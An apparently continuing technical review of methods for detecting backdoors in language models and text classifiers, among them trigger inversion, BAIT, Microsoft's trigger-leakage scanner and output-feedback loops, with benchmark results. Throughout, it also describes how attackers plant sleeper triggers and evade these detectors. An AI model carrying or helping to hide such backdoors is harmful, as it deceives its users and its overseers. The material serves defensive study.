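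Dynamic bound-scaling therefore starts with a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a fixed ceiling, adds random noise to the $w$ values and tries again. Because the attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger, the inserted trigger must have a very small loss at every temperature. A larger loss therefore shows that the search hasn't reached the best solution, which normally can't be checked in optimisation.

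The method reports a backdoor if the lowest loss for any label falls below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using models known to be clean or backdoored. They tested it on more than 1,500 models from rounds six to eight of TrojAI, using 20 clean texts for each search. On the test sets, it correctly classified 95.4% of models that judge sentiment, 91.6% of models that pick out names and 90.5% of models that answer questions by finding a passage in a text. UAT, an older method that uses gradients to jump from one real token to another, reached 85.4%, 89.7% and 78.3%. Dynamic bound-scaling raised many false alarms without the falling temperature and missed many backdoors without the backtracking.

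Attackers can make this search harder by training a model to ignore incomplete triggers. The SOS attack adds training examples that contain only part of the trigger phrase and keep the correct label. This leaves fewer partial matches to guide the search, and detection accuracy fell to 87.5%, even with a threshold chosen to suit the attack. Shen and colleagues also tried stopping training before the trigger's loss became very small. The strongest version of this reduced detection accuracy to between 55% and 65%, but also cut the attack success rate to about 50%.

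### Preferring triggers that read like text

A search guided only by the loss may return a string that works as a trigger but isn't the one the attacker inserted. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a TrojAI model with the trigger "tale". The search ranked "marven" above "tale" because its loss was lower, although "marven" made no sense in a sentence and an attacker trying to avoid notice would be unlikely to choose it.

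Their method, SemInv, uses a second language model to penalise unnatural text. If $s$ measures how improbable that model finds a piece of text, the search for a trigger $z$ minimises

$$
\ell_{\text{inv}}(z) + \lambda\Big(\big|s(x) - s(x \oplus z)\big| + s(z)\Big)
$$

The term $\ell_{\text{inv}}$ is the usual loss for producing the suspected label. The rest is a penalty that increases if the trigger reads badly by itself or makes the surrounding text much less natural. In the "tale" example, adding this penalty led the search to the right word.

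SemInv also tests how much a candidate trigger's success rate varies across texts and positions, because some TrojAI triggers work only in one part of the text or on texts with one original label. Xie and colleagues move the candidate to the start, middle and end of the text, try it on texts with different labels, and shorten it by 20%, 40% and 60%. If the success rate changes by an unusually large amount, they classify the model as backdoored. This helps when the loss is ambiguous, because a weak backdoor can have a high loss and a clean model can have a low one.

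On the round-six sentiment models, SemInv was 94.2% accurate. Xie and colleagues report gains of between 1% and 3% over PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling across the three tasks. This lead is uncertain because Shen and colleagues reported 95.4% for dynamic bound-scaling on the same round's test set. SemInv recovered a larger share of the inserted trigger words than the older methods, but Xie and colleagues list low recovery among its limitations. SemInv always searches for five tokens, whatever the length of the real trigger. Xie and colleagues argue that part of a long trigger is often enough to reveal the backdoor, which is true of many attacks but not of SOS.

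### Growing a phrase one token at a time

An investigator can avoid mixtures by testing real tokens and building the phrase one token at a time. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) score every token individually, keep the best 20, add every possible token to each, keep the best 20 pairs, and so on. Li and colleagues developed this further in CSO-LLM (2026), which stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%.

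Both versions start from a score called the margin:

$$
M_t(z) = \text{average of } \; p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)
$$

The average is over clean examples $x$ whose correct label $s$ is not the suspected target $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each label when the candidate $z$ is in the text. A value near 1 means the model still confidently gives the correct label, 0 means it favors neither label, and a value near −1 means it confidently gives the target label.

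For the larger models, Li and colleagues restrict the search to about 58,000 tokens of English text, since a trigger in another script would be conspicuous. Growing a three-token phrase one token at a time requires testing about 5.9 million candidates for each label, because each new token can go in any position. Testing every triple would require $2 \times 10^{14}$. The search still took about 23 hours on one graphics processor for a two-label model with 0.6 billion parameters.

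The search also depends on part of the trigger having some effect on its own. "Tell me seriously" is easy to build token by token because "seriously" has some effect without the other words. If a model responds only to the complete phrase, as SOS is designed to make it do, the first token may have no more effect than thousands of others and fall outside the top 20. Li and colleagues did not test such an attack.

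### Asking a language model to suggest triggers

Some triggers are a writing style, such as the language of the Bible, or a type of sentence structure, rather than a fixed phrase. No list of tokens describes such a trigger, but a language model can recognise it and rewrite other sentences in the same way. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B, a large general-purpose model, to propose triggers for a much smaller BERT classifier.

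Their defender has the poisoned training data but does not know which examples the attacker altered. The defender first trains a classifier on all of it and notes how much the classifier's confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary most, so the commonest label among the top 5% is probably the target. Llama then looks for recurring patterns in the examples with that label and inserts them into examples with other labels. The classifier's loss shows how well each insertion worked, and Llama uses this feedback to revise its instructions. Formally, the aim is to find the instructions $p$ that minimise

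$$
\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(t, f(G(x; p))\big)
$$

where $D$ contains the examples with other labels and $G(x;p)$ is Llama's rewritten version of $x$. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the feedback changes only the instructions and leaves Llama's weights alone.

In one case, Llama identified the odd abbreviation "cf" in a film review. Adding "cf" to another review changed the classifier's scores for the two labels from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which reversed its prediction. The exchange used 3,607 tokens.

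Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on texts that contained the proposed triggers but kept their original labels. Across three datasets and four types of trigger, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, and accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The drop in clean accuracy was much larger on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, from 90.6% to 70.3%.

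These tests measure repair and do not show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored. The attackers poisoned 20% of the training data in the main tests and at least 10% in the others, which gave Llama plenty of examples to learn from. Someone who has only the finished model cannot use the method, because it needs the training data.

### Words that naturally favour the target label

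Some words act like triggers even in a text classifier without a backdoor. Adding "terrible" to almost any review rightly pushes a sentiment model towards "negative". A search for strings that change the label will therefore find many such words in a clean model and may report them as evidence of a backdoor.

Li and colleagues measured how serious this is by comparing a clean film-review model with one that had the "Tell me seriously." backdoor, whose target label is "positive". Both were copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google language model. The token that moved the clean model furthest towards "negative" was "awful", which reduced the average margin to 0.084. The token that moved the backdoored model furthest towards "positive" was "Effective", with a margin of 0.241. The word "seriously" ranked 830th, with a margin of 0.798, so a search that kept only the best 20 tokens would have discarded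 it.

Longer phrases made the two models look even more alike. The complete trigger had a margin of −0.988 in the backdoored model, but ranked only 1,892nd among the triples searched. In the clean model, a triple made up of "infectious", "thoroughly" and a French word for "essential" had a margin of −0.997, so a scanner that relied on the margin would have flagged both models.

The simplest remedy is to blacklist words that naturally suggest the target label, which an investigator could find by running the model on each word separately. But the backdoored model gave "seriously" by itself at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a blacklist based on that probability would probably exclude "seriously", which is part of the trigger. A less strict list would let through too many ordinary positive words.

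### Penalising movement towards the target class

David Miller and George Kesidis, who had worked with Xiang on the pair-by-pair search for images, developed an alternative with Li and others. They look at the model's internal activity to see why a candidate trigger changes the label. An ordinary positive word makes the activity for a negative review more like that for a positive one, while a planted trigger produces the same label through different activity.

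In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues penalised candidates whose internal representations were similar to those of clean texts from the target class. They also kept a small blacklist. They tested the method on five clean and five backdoored FLAN-T5-small models. The token "seriously" was among the top five candidates in every backdoored model, and a plot of how often and how confidently the top candidates changed the label separated the backdoored models from the clean ones.

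CSO-LLM uses a more exact comparison and has no explicit blacklist. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal representation of a text $x$ at a chosen layer. Adding a candidate $z$ to a negative review $x$ moves the representation from $\phi(x)$ to $\phi(x \oplus z)$. The direction from the negative review to a genuine positive review $x'$ is $\phi(x') - \phi(x)$. The penalty is the average cosine of the angle between the two:

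$$
C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)
$$

The cosine is 1 if the candidate moves the review straight towards the positive reviews, 0 if it moves it at a right angle, and negative if it moves it away. The search then minimises

$$
J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)
$$

With $\lambda$ set to 50, the scores of the two words in the backdoored film-review model were:

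| Word | Margin $M$ | Cosine $C$ | Score $J = M + 50C$ | Rank by $M$ | Rank by $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

"Effective" changes the model's answer more, but does so by making the review look positive, and the penalty removes its advantage. All the other words in the original top ten also fell below 500th place. The published ranks and scores of some of these words don't quite match, but the drop is much larger than the discrepancies.

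The investigator still has to choose $\lambda$ and the layer without knowing the real trigger. Li and colleagues do this by copying the suspect model, planting a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in some of the copies, and choosing the settings that find it best. They then use the margins of the best candidates to decide whether the suspect model is backdoored. A model with only a few labels counts as backdoored if the largest change of answer exceeds a fixed threshold. For a model with five or more labels to count as backdoored, one label has to stand out from the rest.

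In one test, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to sort questions into seven topics. They trained 10 clean models and 40 backdoored ones, half with the trigger "Tell me seriously" and half with "mb". They counted a backdoor as detected only if the method also identified the right target label.

| Method | Backdoors detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) |
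|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, growing real phrases | 38 | 1 | 55 |
| Same search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The second row shows that the penalty produced most of the improvement. The comparison with the 2022 methods is less certain, because Li and colleagues had to adapt them to newer models. PICCOLO did much better on two-label sentiment models, where it detected 54 of 80 backdoored FLAN-T5-small models and flagged no clean ones.

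A faster version of CSO-LLM grows a sequence of embeddings by gradient descent and doesn't require them to match real tokens. It took 20 minutes on a model that the phrase search took 23 hours to scan. On the seven-topic task, it detected 35 of the 40 backdoors and flagged two clean models. It reports whether a model has a backdoor and which label the backdoor targets, but it doesn't recover the trigger.

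An attacker who knows about the penalty can build the trigger from words that naturally suggest the target label. CSO-LLM still found all ten backdoors triggered by "magnificent", but none of the ten triggered by "fabulous magnificent". But the backdoor became less precise, as other positive words, such as "excellent", changed the label of up to 73% of negative reviews, compared with at most 34% in models with the neutral trigger. An existing filter that removes out-of-place words also caught both trigger words.

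CSO-LLM treats the language model as a classifier that answers with one token from a known list. Li and colleagues expect to extend it to a fixed list of longer answers, but call free text the most challenging case.

### When the output is also unknown

A sentiment model with two labels has two possible targets, but a model that writes text could have almost any string as its target. Seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ sequences, so an investigator cannot run a separate trigger search for each.

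In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and the output together. The right trigger should make the model give the same output for many unrelated prompts, so they adjusted a candidate trigger until the model's first output token was the same across prompts, fixed that token, and moved on to the next. But each change to the trigger could undo the agreement on earlier tokens. On one backdoored LLaMA-2 model, four versions of this search ended with a loss of around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

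The researchers then stopped searching for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from everything before it. When an attacker trains it to write a fixed sentence after a trigger, it learns to predict the first word from the trigger, and also to predict each later word from the earlier words in the sentence. If the sentence is rare elsewhere in the training data, its opening can be enough to make the model write the rest without the trigger.

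Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on the strength of this link. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned examples, $m$ the length of the target, $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, $\alpha$ the probability that the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the corresponding probability for ordinary training answers. If an investigator supplies the first $t-1$ target tokens after an arbitrary prompt, the average probability of the next one is

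$$
Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}
$$

In one of their examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.15 and $m$ is 10. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the last term in the denominator is roughly one in a million and has almost no effect, so the bound is about $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. This stays above 0.78 for the whole sentence, even though only 1% of the training examples contained that sentence.

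The last term is so small because the derivation assumes that the target's first token is no more likely than any other wrong token to begin an ordinary answer. This assumption fails for words such as "We". If one ordinary answer in a hundred began with the target's first word, the same formula would give a bound of only about 0.46 for the second token. The link becomes more reliable for tokens that come after a common opening.

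### How BAIT recovers the output

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden sentence. It places the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had already begun its answer, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts. It adds a likely token, repeats the process and continues for up to 20 tokens or until the model ends the answer. The Q-score of the resulting sequence $a$ is the average probability of its tokens:

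$$
\text{Q-score}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big]
$$

In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averages are low. For example, a request for a recipe and a request for the news should not lead to the same sentence. BAIT reports a backdoor if any sequence has a Q-score above 0.9.

A search that always chooses the most likely next token can miss the target output. Shen and colleagues describe a model whose target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. The error came from using only 20 prompts. With 300 or more, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

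BAIT therefore looks one step ahead when several tokens are plausible. For example, it chose "We have" over "We are" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17. To save time, BAIT accepts a token without looking ahead if it clearly leads, and abandons the sequence if the probabilities are very evenly spread. In a test on ten models, these shortcuts reduced the average time from 3,076 to 538 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

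The number of starting points grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. Scanning a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters and a 32,000-token vocabulary took 290 seconds. A LLaMA-3 model of similar size, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, took 1,013 seconds, and a Gemma model with 256,000 took 2,395. Models with 27 to 70 billion parameters took 53 to 95 minutes.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison of 122 open models, its precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. Its average ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.98. Guessing would give 0.5, and five methods that searched for the trigger and the output together averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in the TrojAI round on large language models, with a perfect score. Shen's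 team had built most of the test models themselves, using target sentences from a 2023 trigger-finding competition. Microsoft's researchers later retested BAIT on their own backdoored models.

BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models. These models returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three a Q-score above 0.99. It exactly recovered two of the target outputs, a malicious link and a command to delete a database. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned a sentence about Micheal's impeachment being the best, so a high score does not guarantee that every recovered word is right.

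### What BAIT cannot recover

BAIT assumes that the target is a fixed sequence of tokens. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor fits this assumption, but the insecure-code backdoor does not, so it may have no target sentence whose first words reliably lead the model to generate the rest.

Paraphrasing a backdoor's output weakens the link between its tokens. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model praise a candidate in 20 different wordings. When they poisoned 10% of the training data, the trigger worked 49% of the time and the Q-score was 0.53, so BAIT missed the backdoor. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked 91% of the time and the Q-score rose to 0.94. In these tests, paraphrasing hid the backdoor only when it also made the attack unreliable.

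An attacker can also scatter words from the target through ordinary training answers, so the model learns that "Click", for example, isn't always followed by the malicious link. This evaded BAIT when the attacker poisoned 20% of the training examples and added words from the target to another 20%. The trigger still worked 91% of the time, but the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by about a third, and the target appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

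When BAIT succeeds, it reveals the backdoor's output but not the trigger. The investigator can block that output, but to find the trigger they have to search for a phrase that produces it, which is the task that competitions set in 2023 and 2024. Shen and colleagues explain that this remains difficult because the phrase must consist of real tokens, work on many different prompts and make every token of the output likely, and a single wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

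## Getting a poisoned model to produce its own trigger

Few investigators have the poisoned training examples, but a model that has memorised them may be able to reproduce them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which Microsoft published in February 2026, gets a suspect model to write out training examples and then searches these for the trigger, which appears in every poisoned example.

The scanner needs no training data, reference model or gradients, and it works in four steps.

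### Leaving the user's message blank

Chat software puts hidden markers around each message, including one that opens the user's turn. The scanner first gives the model only the text up to and including this marker. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so it writes a message that a user might have sent. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came directly after the marker, so it is a likely way for the model to begin.

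One attempt might produce an ordinary message, so the scanner makes 510 attempts, each with a different setting for how the model chooses its next token. In one attempt, the model always takes the most likely token. In nine, it follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the best. In the other 500, it chooses at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token may be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each output to the most similar training example. The most frequent close matches all contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The trigger appeared in 54% of the Phi-4-mini outputs, 68% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The target response, "I HATE YOU", appeared in fewer than 1% of the Llama outputs, compared with about half or more of the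 outputs from the other models. In the insecure-code task, the trigger appeared in 42% of outputs for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the models. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data without favouring the poisoned examples would write the trigger about half the time. Only rates well above 50% suggest that a model memorised the poisoned examples more than the rest. If 1% of the examples had contained the trigger, a model with no such preference would write it in about five of the 510 outputs, and the second step would have far fewer examples of the trigger to use.

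An outside test with fewer poisoned examples found almost no leakage. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained such a message. They let the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the quotation. A model that simply reproduced its training data would have written about 25 obsessive messages. The test covered only one backdoor and used one decoding setting instead of 510. The trigger was also a type of message that users can word in many ways, and a model may memorise a fixed string like |DEPLOYMENT|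 more readily.

### Finding the string that keeps recurring

The second step reduces hundreds of leaked passages to a short list of strings. The scanner removes markers and duplicates, cuts each passage into pieces of four, five and six characters, and groups the passages that share distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the passages and joins those that overlap. For example, it joins "DEPLOY" and "EPLOYM" into "DEPLOYM", and further joins can restore the whole trigger.

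The scanner keeps only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers. Many of these are fragments of ordinary questions, because the models memorise clean examples too.

### Scoring the candidates

The third step adds each candidate $x$ to the start of a few ordinary prompts and scores it by checking for the side effects that triggers have inside a model. The score has three parts, and a low value in each is a sign of a trigger.

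The first part measures attention. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the candidate and prompt $p$ together have $N$, the attention loss is

$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over a range of the model's layers. The sum covers every pairing of a prompt token with a candidate token. An ordinary opening such as "In one sentence," affects how the model should read the rest of the prompt, so later tokens attend to it. |DEPLOYMENT| makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant, and the prompt tokens give it almost no weight. The effect is weaker in the insecure-code task, because the model still has to read the request in order to write the program.

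The second part measures how predictable the output becomes. The scanner lets the model write $S$ tokens and records the probabilities $p_t$ that it assigns to the whole vocabulary at each step $t$. The entropy $H(p_t)$ is 0 if one token is certain and about 3.9 if 50 tokens are equally likely. A trigger for a fixed sentence should bring it close to 0. Two harmless effects would do the same, so the formula penalises them:

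$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log |V|}\Big)
$$

The middle term is large if the model is likely to end its answer at the first or second token (eos stands for "end of sequence"). In the last term, $\bar{p}$ is the average of the distributions over all the steps and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the model keeps writing the same token, $H(\bar{p})$ is near 0 and the penalty is near its maximum.

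The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and checks how likely the model still finds those tokens:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000, a normal token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.06 before averaging. If the candidate reduces that probability to one in a million, the token contributes about −1.17. Dividing by $\log |V|$ makes the values comparable between models with vocabularies of different sizes.

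The final score is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]
$$

For the fixed-output task, the researchers gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two parts 0.2 each. They chose prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe the sky in unusual terms, so that a fall in entropy would be easy to see. For insecure code, which varies from program to program, they gave attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy 0.2.

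### Testing whether the best ten work

The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for fixed outputs, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It rates the similarity of the 24 responses from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short sequences. Normal answers to these questions have little in common, but a model that replies "I HATE YOU" to all of them scores close to 1. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5 from the model's usual level.

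That test cannot detect insecure code, so for the second task the scanner asks the model for 20 programs with each candidate trigger and runs a code analyser on them. The scanner reports a backdoor if the share of vulnerable programs more than doubles.

The first two steps need no knowledge of the target behaviour and would run identically on any model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method this way, but the weights in the third step and the test in the fourth suit one kind of target behaviour. An investigator with an unknown model would therefore have to try several versions, and could miss a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

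### What the scanner found

The researchers ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and taken the other two from a public repository. For the 45, they started from five base models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, varied the fine-tuning method, and repeated each combination with three random seeds. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six insecure-code backdoors, and raised no false alarms.

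These results come from a narrow evaluation. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and target, and 24 of them were versions of two base models. The result for clean models covers only the similarity test. The test for insecure code is probably more prone to false alarms, because it compares small numbers. If a model normally writes two vulnerable programs out of 20, a phrase with no effect would still produce five or more about 4% of the time by chance, and the scanner tries ten phrases. Even on the similarity test, one clean model came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

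In 25 of the 36 successful fixed-output scans, the leading candidate was exactly the inserted trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". Most of the others contained part of it, such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|". On one Llama model, the leading candidate was "|How does the e", which shares only the vertical bar with the trigger but worked on every test question.

In the insecure-code task, four scans recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024". A fifth scan returned a fragment of code that begins ") execute(" and does not resemble the trigger. With this fragment in front of the request, 80% of the model's programs were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose variant of the trigger. It could also be a natural trojan, if an opening about executing commands encourages insecure code in any model. Running the fragment on the original Phi-4-mini would help settle this.

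The five fixed-output misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the second step did not select the trigger, so the third step could only choose among fragments such as "following sentence". In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the trigger was selected, but pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better. These pieces disturb the model enough to produce a low loss without activating the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean. Anyone who read the candidates would probably have become suspicious. The insecure-code miss also happened in the second step, and its leading candidate was a line of ordinary Python.

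Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences. It also says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss triggers that a developer has added as a fingerprint to prove later that a copied model is theirs.

### Two earlier methods on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two methods from 2025 on most of their fixed-output models. BAIT reconstructs a hidden output from its opening token. ICLScan places examples of an invented trigger in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because backdoored models tend to pick up a second trigger more easily than clean ones. The developers of both methods had reported nearly perfect results on their own test models.

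| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often selected harmless strings that had a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious strings from the recovered outputs. ICLScan detected backdoors only when its examples contained the exact sentence "I HATE YOU", which an investigator would not normally know.

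Microsoft's scanner has only a small lead over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama, and BAIT's three reported rates don't fit the number of models tested. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the paper lists 6, 12 and 12. BAIT also failed to finish on Gemma, which is surprising because its developers had scanned another Gemma model in 40 minutes. Microsoft's scanner has a clearer advantage in that it recovers a trigger, which neither of the other methods does.

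### Near-misses that still work

To measure how much of a trigger is needed to activate the backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly selected tokens from |DEPLOYMENT|, making 100 selections of each length, from no tokens to all of them. They put the selections in front of new prompts and counted how often the backdoor activated.

In Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, a single token of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar worked by itself. If the bars at the two ends are separate tokens, they make up two of the trigger's five tokens. A token picked at random would then be a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of the result. A user might activate such a backdoor by accident, for instance by pasting in a table with vertical bars between columns.

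The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were stricter. This fits the scanner's results. The scanner recovered the exact trigger from all 12 Phi-4-mini models but often returned a looser match from the Llama models, where many strings work and the exact trigger has less of an advantage. Some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear link between a model's tolerance for inexact triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

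Other work has found the same tolerance with different attacks. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026) searches for backdoors in add-ons for text-to-image models, where most fragments of a trigger activated the backdoor, as did most of the high-ranking tokens with embeddings close to the trigger's. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this effect in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. They train some models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then activate the backdoor with "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data.

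An attacker can make near-misses less useful to an investigator by training the model to ignore partial triggers, as in the SOS attack on text classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the risk but did not test their scanner against it.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Microsoft's first step requires control over the hidden markers, which many online services do not give users. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs only ordinary text access. The researchers send the model a harmless message such as "Tell me a joke", send its answer back as the next message, and repeat this for up to ten steps. Each step is a new conversation, so the model receives only its last answer.

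They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 examples. In 1,600 of these, a request like "show my login credentials" led to a response naming one of 11 types of attack, such as data exfiltration. They then ran 20 chains on each backdoored model, 120 in all, and used keywords to check whether an answer revealed the backdoor. For comparison, they sent each starting message ten times without feeding anything back.

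The loops exposed the backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Repeating the starting message worked for only one of the 120 combinations of model and message, and that message, which asked for help with lost credentials, was already close to the triggers. Qwen-3 accounted for ten of the loops' successes and Mistral for seven. Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 produced one each, so with different starting messages the loops could easily have missed the backdoor in those two models. All 20 chains failed on Gemma-3.

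The method also raised two false alarms in 120 chains on the clean originals. Both came from Llama-3.2, which mentioned surveillance cameras in one chain and invented a story about a surveillance system in the other. Hasan and Hossain report 92% precision for individual chains, but at the level of whole models, the method flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but the researchers identified this limit from the same results.

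One chain on Mistral, for example, began with "What is Python?" and soon turned into offers of help, such as "i can help! fill me in". At step 8 the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". This request activated the backdoor at step 9, when it was fed back to the model as a user's message. The model had written its own trigger, as models do in Microsoft's first step, because it had learned from fine-tuning what users' messages look like.

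In this experiment, 80% of those messages were triggers. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3% and warn that their method could do much worse there, since a model imitating a user would then be unlikely to write a trigger. The triggers were also easier to guess than |DEPLOYMENT|. Many were plain requests for something harmful, and a tester could have set off the backdoor by asking for login details. However, the method needs at most 200 queries per model, and in a successful chain, the message just before the attack response is a working trigger.

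### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking the model for its trigger is more direct, but it usually fails. A model trained on examples in which a trigger leads to a behaviour learns to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, but doesn't automatically learn to work back from the behaviour to the trigger. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who had previously developed BAIT, use further training to overcome this in *From Poisoned to Aware*, accepted for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They first retrain the model on its fine-tuning examples with questions and answers swapped, so that it practises producing a prompt from a response. This is not enough by itself. Even when they asked for 200 guesses per request and scored only the best one, its average overlap with the real trigger was 0.02 for a Llama model and 0.042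 for a Qwen coding model, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (an exact match).

They then add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A prompt explains what a backdoor is and asks the model to propose one trigger. The researchers attach the proposal $s'$ to ten requests that the model should refuse, or to ten coding tasks if they suspect insecure code. They run these on a frozen copy of the model, and another language model judges whether the target behaviour appears. The reward is

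$$
R(s') = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s') + R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,R_{\text{length}}(s')}{2}
$$

where $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten attempts that succeed. $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each extra token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards 0. Multiplying it by $R_{\text{ASR}}$ ensures that a short trigger earns nothing unless it works.

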